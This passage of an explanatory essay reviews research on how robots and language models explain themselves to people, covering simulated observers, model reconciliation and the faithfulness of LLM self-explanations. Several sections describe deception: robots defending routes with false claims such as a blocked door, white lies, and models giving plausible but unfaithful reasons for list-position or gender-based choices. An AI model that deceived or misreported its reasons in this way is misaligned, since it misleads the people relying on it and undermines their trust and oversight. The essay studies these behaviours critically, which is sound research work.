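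These models date from 2023, and newer ones are much harder to confuse. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini new versions of stories that had misled GPT-3. The newer models reason step by step before answering, and they solved most of the altered stories. Claude did better with its reasoning switched on. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind.

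Two kinds of change still caused errors. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude predicted that Adu would look for the flower on the chest, which would be the right answer in the Sally-Anne test. It is wrong here, apparently because the flower is lying in the open and Adu would see it on coming back. None of the five models the researchers tested, including Claude without reasoning, solved either version of this problem.

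De Haan and colleagues used only a few stories of each kind, and none involved a person watching a robot. Their results suggest that newer models would do better on Verma's test, but don't establish it. The remaining mistakes still matter for robots because an observer's beliefs depend on what is in plain view. In the kitchen example, a simulator might predict that the user will be puzzled when the robot walks past the refrigerator, although the user can see through the open door that the refrigerator is empty.

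### Checking a simulator against people

Researchers usually justify using a simulator by showing that it reproduced the results of an earlier human study. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that this isn't enough to treat the simulator's results in a new study as evidence about people. They cite a comparison with 156 psychology and management experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

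This kind of error is especially damaging in tests of explanations, because a researcher who tests only simulators could recommend explanations that help the simulators but not people. Checking a simulator only against studies in which explanations helped people wouldn't reveal the problem, so the check also has to include studies in which they didn't.

A simulator can make errors and still be useful for choosing between two explanations, as long as it ranks them as people would. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) examines when this happens, using 14 models and five human studies of explanations. The ranking depends on how much the simulator's error differs between the explanations. Suppose people rate explanation A half a point higher than explanation B. If the simulator overrates A by 1 point and B by 1.2, it still ranks A higher. If it overrates B by 1.6 instead, it ranks B higher. The simulator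 therefore has to be more accurate when the difference between two explanations is small.

Another approach is to measure the simulator's error and correct for it. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. A researcher tests people on a small sample, runs the simulator on the same sample, and then runs it on a much larger one. A simple version estimates the average human result as

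$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( y_i - f(x_i) \bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the simulator's answer, $y_i$ is a person's answer, $N$ is the size of the large sample and $n$ is the size of the small one. The second term is the average difference between people's answers and the simulator's. For example, explanations might raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points in the large sample and 28 points in the small one, but raise people's accuracy by 3 points in the small one. The estimate for people would then be $30 + (3 - 28) = 5$ points.

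The correction works only if the small sample represents the cases and people the researcher cares about. It also saves few participants if the simulator's errors vary a lot from case to case, because the researcher then needs many people to measure the average error. If agreement is as low as in Hong and Roth's January study, the simulator might add very little to the human data.

Hullman's group sees a more modest use for simulators in planning studies, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which of many explanations to test on people. Even then, a researcher should look at more than the final scores. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people in a test of algorithms that learn a user's writing style. The model's writing and judgements showed signs of bias and a lack of depth that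 kept it from simulating people accurately.

A simulated observer also has to reproduce the gaps in understanding that the explanation is meant to fill. Researchers could check this by giving people and the simulator the same outdated map, then comparing which routes they label as puzzling and which corrections help. The simulator's mistakes should match a person's about as often as two people's mistakes match each other. Replacing the explanation with an irrelevant one should also worsen the simulator's predictions as much as it worsens people's. In the rescue study by Chakraborti's group, people often didn't ask about routes that looked suboptimal on their map. A simulator that noticed every shorter route and always asked would fit the theory of model reconciliation better than those participants did, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

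## Whether an explanation should fit the agent or the listener

An explanation can satisfy an observer without being true. Suppose the kitchen robot's user would accept "The refrigerator is broken" as the reason for the trip to the pantry. A robot with a good estimate of the user's beliefs could predict this, and might also predict that the false answer would end the conversation faster than the true one. The better an agent models its observer, the more it matters whether its explanations must be true and whether they must reflect how it reached its decision.

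### Explanations that are shorter because they are false

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a rescue worker in a damaged building whose teammate asks about an oddly indirect route. The teammate's old map shows a direct way through a door on the left, but rubble now blocks that way further along. Reporting one patch of rubble wouldn't justify the route, so a truthful explanation has to list every patch. Saying that the door itself is blocked would explain the route in one sentence, but it would be false.

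Chakraborti and colleagues restrict the search used for model reconciliation to corrections that agree with the agent's model. Without that restriction, a robot could use the search to find this lie. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the method that learns from people's reactions has no such restriction.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, set out what happens when a designer removes the restriction. What they call persuasion is model reconciliation with the agent's own model left out of the input:

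$$\langle M^R, M_h^R, \pi \rangle \;\longrightarrow\; \langle M_h^R, \pi \rangle$$

The agent still has to make the plan $\pi$ optimal in the observer's updated model. But the plan no longer has to be optimal in the agent's own model, so the agent could use the same procedure to defend a bad plan.

In their example, a robot needs two true corrections to explain its route to a swimming pool, but only one false one. It can claim that a certain door doesn't exist, which they call a lie of omission because it removes something from the model, or that rubble blocks the door, which they call a lie of commission because it adds something. The first name is confusing, since the robot denies that the door exists and doesn't merely leave it out.

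They also point out that telling the truth is computationally easier, because there are far more false models than true corrections. Suppose the two models have 20 features each and share 18. Truthful corrections can change only the four features on which the models differ, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possible models. If the agent may add or remove any of the 22 features that appear in either model, there are $2^{22}$ possible models, or about four million. The difference offers little protection against lying, however, because the search stops at the first explanation that works. An agent that needs two true corrections may have to test four single corrections and six pairs, while one that needs only a single false change has to test at most 22.

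A lie also stays in the observer's model after the conversation ends. A commander who believes that a usable door is blocked may later send an injured person the long way round. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the agent may be wrong about the situation, for example because of a faulty sensor, so a lie meant to help the team could harm it. They expect people to forgive this less easily than an honest mistake.

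### What people say they would accept

Chakraborti and Kambhampati presented the rescue scenario and several others to 147 people. Of these, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled its human teammate, and 48 imagined misleading a robot teammate. About 60% of those who imagined misleading a robot viewed the lie about the door favourably, a larger share than in the other two groups. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, only that group still viewed the lie favourably.

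Sreedharan and his co-authors cite this work as evidence that laypeople are open to an agent deceiving them when the deception is sure to help the team. The most relevant group for that claim is the 50 people who judged a robot misleading a human, and their approval depended on the human not finding out. The questions also stated that the lie would work, so participants didn't have to weigh the risk that it would fail.

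The participants also judged a third explanation, that the left and right parts of the building aren't connected in the upper part of the map. This is true, but the rescuer hadn't thought about the route in those terms while planning it. When a human teammate gave this explanation, more than half of the participants approved and only 15% objected. Approval was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave it.

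The possible answers to the teammate differ in more than whether they are true:

| Explanation of the route | True | Reflects how the route was planned | Satisfies the teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the patches of rubble | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it takes longer |
| One patch of rubble | Yes | In part | No |
| The two parts aren't connected up there | Yes | No | Yes |
| The door is blocked | No | No | Yes |

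An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the behaviour. The participants seem to have cared more about truth than faithfulness, at least when the unfaithful explanation fairly summarised the situation.

### When leaving something out misleads

A minimal explanation can leave some of the observer's false beliefs in place. Whether this does harm depends on what the observer does next. If the observer assumes the robot went to the pantry because it prefers the drinks there, the trip no longer seems strange and the robot has nothing to explain. But the observer may later open the refrigerator expecting a cold drink.

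Explicable behaviour can mislead in the same way, and *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) points out that it can reinforce a false idea of the agent. The paper suggests that this might count as a white lie, since the aim is only to make the interaction easier. A more cautious agent would consider only the plans that are optimal in its own model and pick the one closest to what the observer expects. This would still leave the false belief uncorrected, but the agent wouldn't act against its own judgement to preserve it.

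Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the agent with a doctor, who also knows more than the person being helped. An ancient Greek text on medical conduct advised doctors to conceal most things from their patients, because bad news could make them worse. Support for such concealment has declined among doctors and patients. In the 2004 case *Chester v Afshar*, a surgeon was held liable for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis. Another problem is that placebos work only while patients trust their doctor, and that trust erodes as people learn that doctors deceive them.

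White lies put trust most at risk when they come from a household robot, which has to explain itself to the same person for years. One discovered lie could make its user doubt every later explanation, including the true ones. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid such deception or get people's consent to it in advance. Consent would be easier to justify for simplification than for false statements, because a user can ask for more detail but can't easily tell which statements to doubt.

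### Robot explanations that researchers haven't checked

A robot may also give an unfaithful explanation even if nobody designed it to mislead. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction using seven criteria from research on explainable AI. One criterion is fidelity, which means that explanations reflect the system's real decision process. None of the eight studies had examined fidelity, although all had run tests with people.

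The review is short and its scoring is rough. It counted any study with human participants as having assessed plausibility and brevity, and any study with at least 100 participants as having assessed robustness and consistency. Some of the studies weren't about robots explaining themselves. For example, Verma's group tested whether GPT-4 can judge how a robot's behaviour looks to an observer. The result therefore shows a gap in what researchers measured, but it doesn't show how often robots' explanations are unfaithful.

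The gap still matters because ratings of satisfaction or trust can't reveal an unfaithful explanation. Bauer and colleagues propose, but have not tested, combining a model of the user with methods that show the robot's own reasoning, such as behaviour trees, which represent a robot's decisions as a branching diagram.

### Agents with no stated plan to report

When an agent plans with an explicit model that lists facts, actions and costs, a designer can check whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with that model. A language model has no such list. Its explanation is more generated text, which can differ from the process that produced its answer.

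In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning referred to the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Most people would accept popularity as a reason, and it would lead them to expect the same choice from a reordered list.

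Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models are especially likely to give explanations that are more convincing than faithful, because they are trained to be coherent and helpful and tend to agree with the user. In studies the paper reviews, people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model has any access to the process behind its answer, because it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer.

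A model's mistaken explanation of itself isn't necessarily a lie. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for its truth. It uses the term "negligent falsehood" for a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The second term fits such an explanation better, and using it doesn't require deciding whether the model intended to deceive.

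### How much explanations reveal about a model's answers

Researchers cannot compare a language model's explanation directly with its true reasons, so they test the explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps others predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions of model behaviour made with and without explanations, for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In one task, a model decides from a description whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Five simulators then predict its decision about a similar patient.

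Mayne and colleagues took the similar cases from real datasets instead of having a language model write them. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. They used 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects including health, income and moral dilemmas.

If predictors already do well without explanations, there is little room for improvement. Mayne's group therefore divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, and calls the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

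$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%:

$$\frac{0.8205 - 0.7250}{1 - 0.7250} = \frac{0.0955}{0.2750} \approx 0.347$$

The explanations therefore removed about a third of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative NSG would mean the explanations made predictions worse. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to almost 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models had higher NSGs, but size made no consistent difference among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

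A plausible explanation might help even if it contained no information about the model's real reasons. To test this, the researchers swapped each explanation for one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations raised NSG by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more in all five families. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, contrary to what Herrewijnen and colleagues expect. But the advantage is small. In the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's.

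The gain also depended on the predictor. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker predictors, from 65.0% to 76.9%, but raised that of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Without explanations, all five predicted too often that the model would change its answer, and explanations roughly halved this error for three of them. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting a bias in the predictors that people don't share. No people took part, and in earlier tests simulators gained much more from explanations than people did.

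### Explanations that mislead everyone

An explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 5 to 15% of cases, including 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

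GPT-5.2's explanation looks shaped to please the listener, because the principle it gave is easier to defend than a preference based on gender. But that wasn't the general pattern. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in sex, race or age didn't. Mayne and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations come mostly from models' difficulty in describing how they use complicated information, and less from hiding social bias.

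The averages also hide large differences between topics. NSG was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions considerably worse, with an NSG of −30.4%. Someone who knew only the average would trust this model's explanations of its answers to the dilemmas too much. The researchers warn that an average-case measure may not be enough where safety is critical.

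### Explaining unexpected behaviour

A study from August 2026 produced a less favourable result. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses and investigates it by experiment. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns a number from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2. The model described the range as 2 to 9. It made this sort of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, so the names had misled it.

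The researchers used thousands of these investigations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour. Five simulators then predicted whether a change to the prompt would change what the model did. Before training, the models' explanations didn't help the simulators. After training, they helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but those causes were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict a good deal from the conversation itself, so wrong explanations could mislead them in more cases where they would otherwise have been right.

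Karvonen's group suggests that the difference from Mayne's results may come from the tasks. Mayne's models sorted cases described by a short list of features, while Karvonen's models had to account for odd behaviour in long, varied conversations. Karvonen's cases are closer to those where an observer would ask for an explanation. They are also harder than everyday cases, because the system selected them for being unexpected.

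The test may understate what the models learned, since a correct explanation might not mention the change the simulator had to judge. When there was a single clear trigger, the trained models named it more often than before training. But the same system produced both the training data and the test, so Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the parameters would change their answer. Both models then did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outside observer. An agent might therefore be more reliable when the observer suggests a possible cause than when it has to find the cause itself. In a separate test with two small models, a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour just as well as the other model did after the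 same training. This result shows no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne's group found, although the two studies measured it differently.

On narrower tasks, training can make explanations more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models on one-word explanations chosen by a method that estimates which words influenced an answer. Faithfulness improved on all three classification tasks, with signs of improvement on tasks the models hadn't trained on. How well this training works depends on how well the method identifies the influential words.

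### Meeting both aims

An agent with an explicit planning model can largely fit its explanation to both itself and the listener. It uses its own model to determine which statements are true, and its estimate of the observer's model to choose which of them to give. The resulting explanation is usually longer than the most convenient lie. In the swimming pool example, it takes two corrections instead of one. The agent can also give a true summary that it didn't use in planning, as long as the summary doesn't lead the observer to expect the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

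Measures such as NSG suit this standard because they score an explanation by what it lets someone predict. Telling a teammate that two parts of a building aren't connected would help them predict the robot's next route, even though the robot didn't use that fact to plan. For the same reason, NSG isn't a pure measure of faithfulness. A perfectly accurate account of a network's internal calculations would score zero if no predictor could understand it.

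Some evidence suggests that the aims support each other in language models too. Mayne's group compared the Qwen models' explanations for users with the reasoning the models had written before answering. The explanations helped predictors more, even though they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their answers by editing the input so that their own answer would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits overlapped more with the parts of the text that people considered important.

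An explanation can most easily fit both the agent and the listener when the model relies on the same information as people do. Otherwise the two aims conflict. For example, if a model chooses a show because of its place in a list, the faithful explanation sounds strange, and a model that has learned what listeners accept will tend to cite the show's popularity instead. An agent that adapts to its listener needs some independent evidence about its own behaviour to prevent this.

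Experiments like Karvonen's can supply that evidence for roughly one to two dollars per investigation with a leading model, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. A language model could then word the findings for a particular listener. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose this division of work, with a check that the wording hasn't added or lost a cause. The process would be too slow for a robot that has to answer at once, and nobody has yet shown that the explanations help people. Until such checks are practical, a language model can offer its reason as a guess and name a change that would test it. If it can't support the reason that would satisfy the listener, it should say that it doesn't know why it acted as it did.
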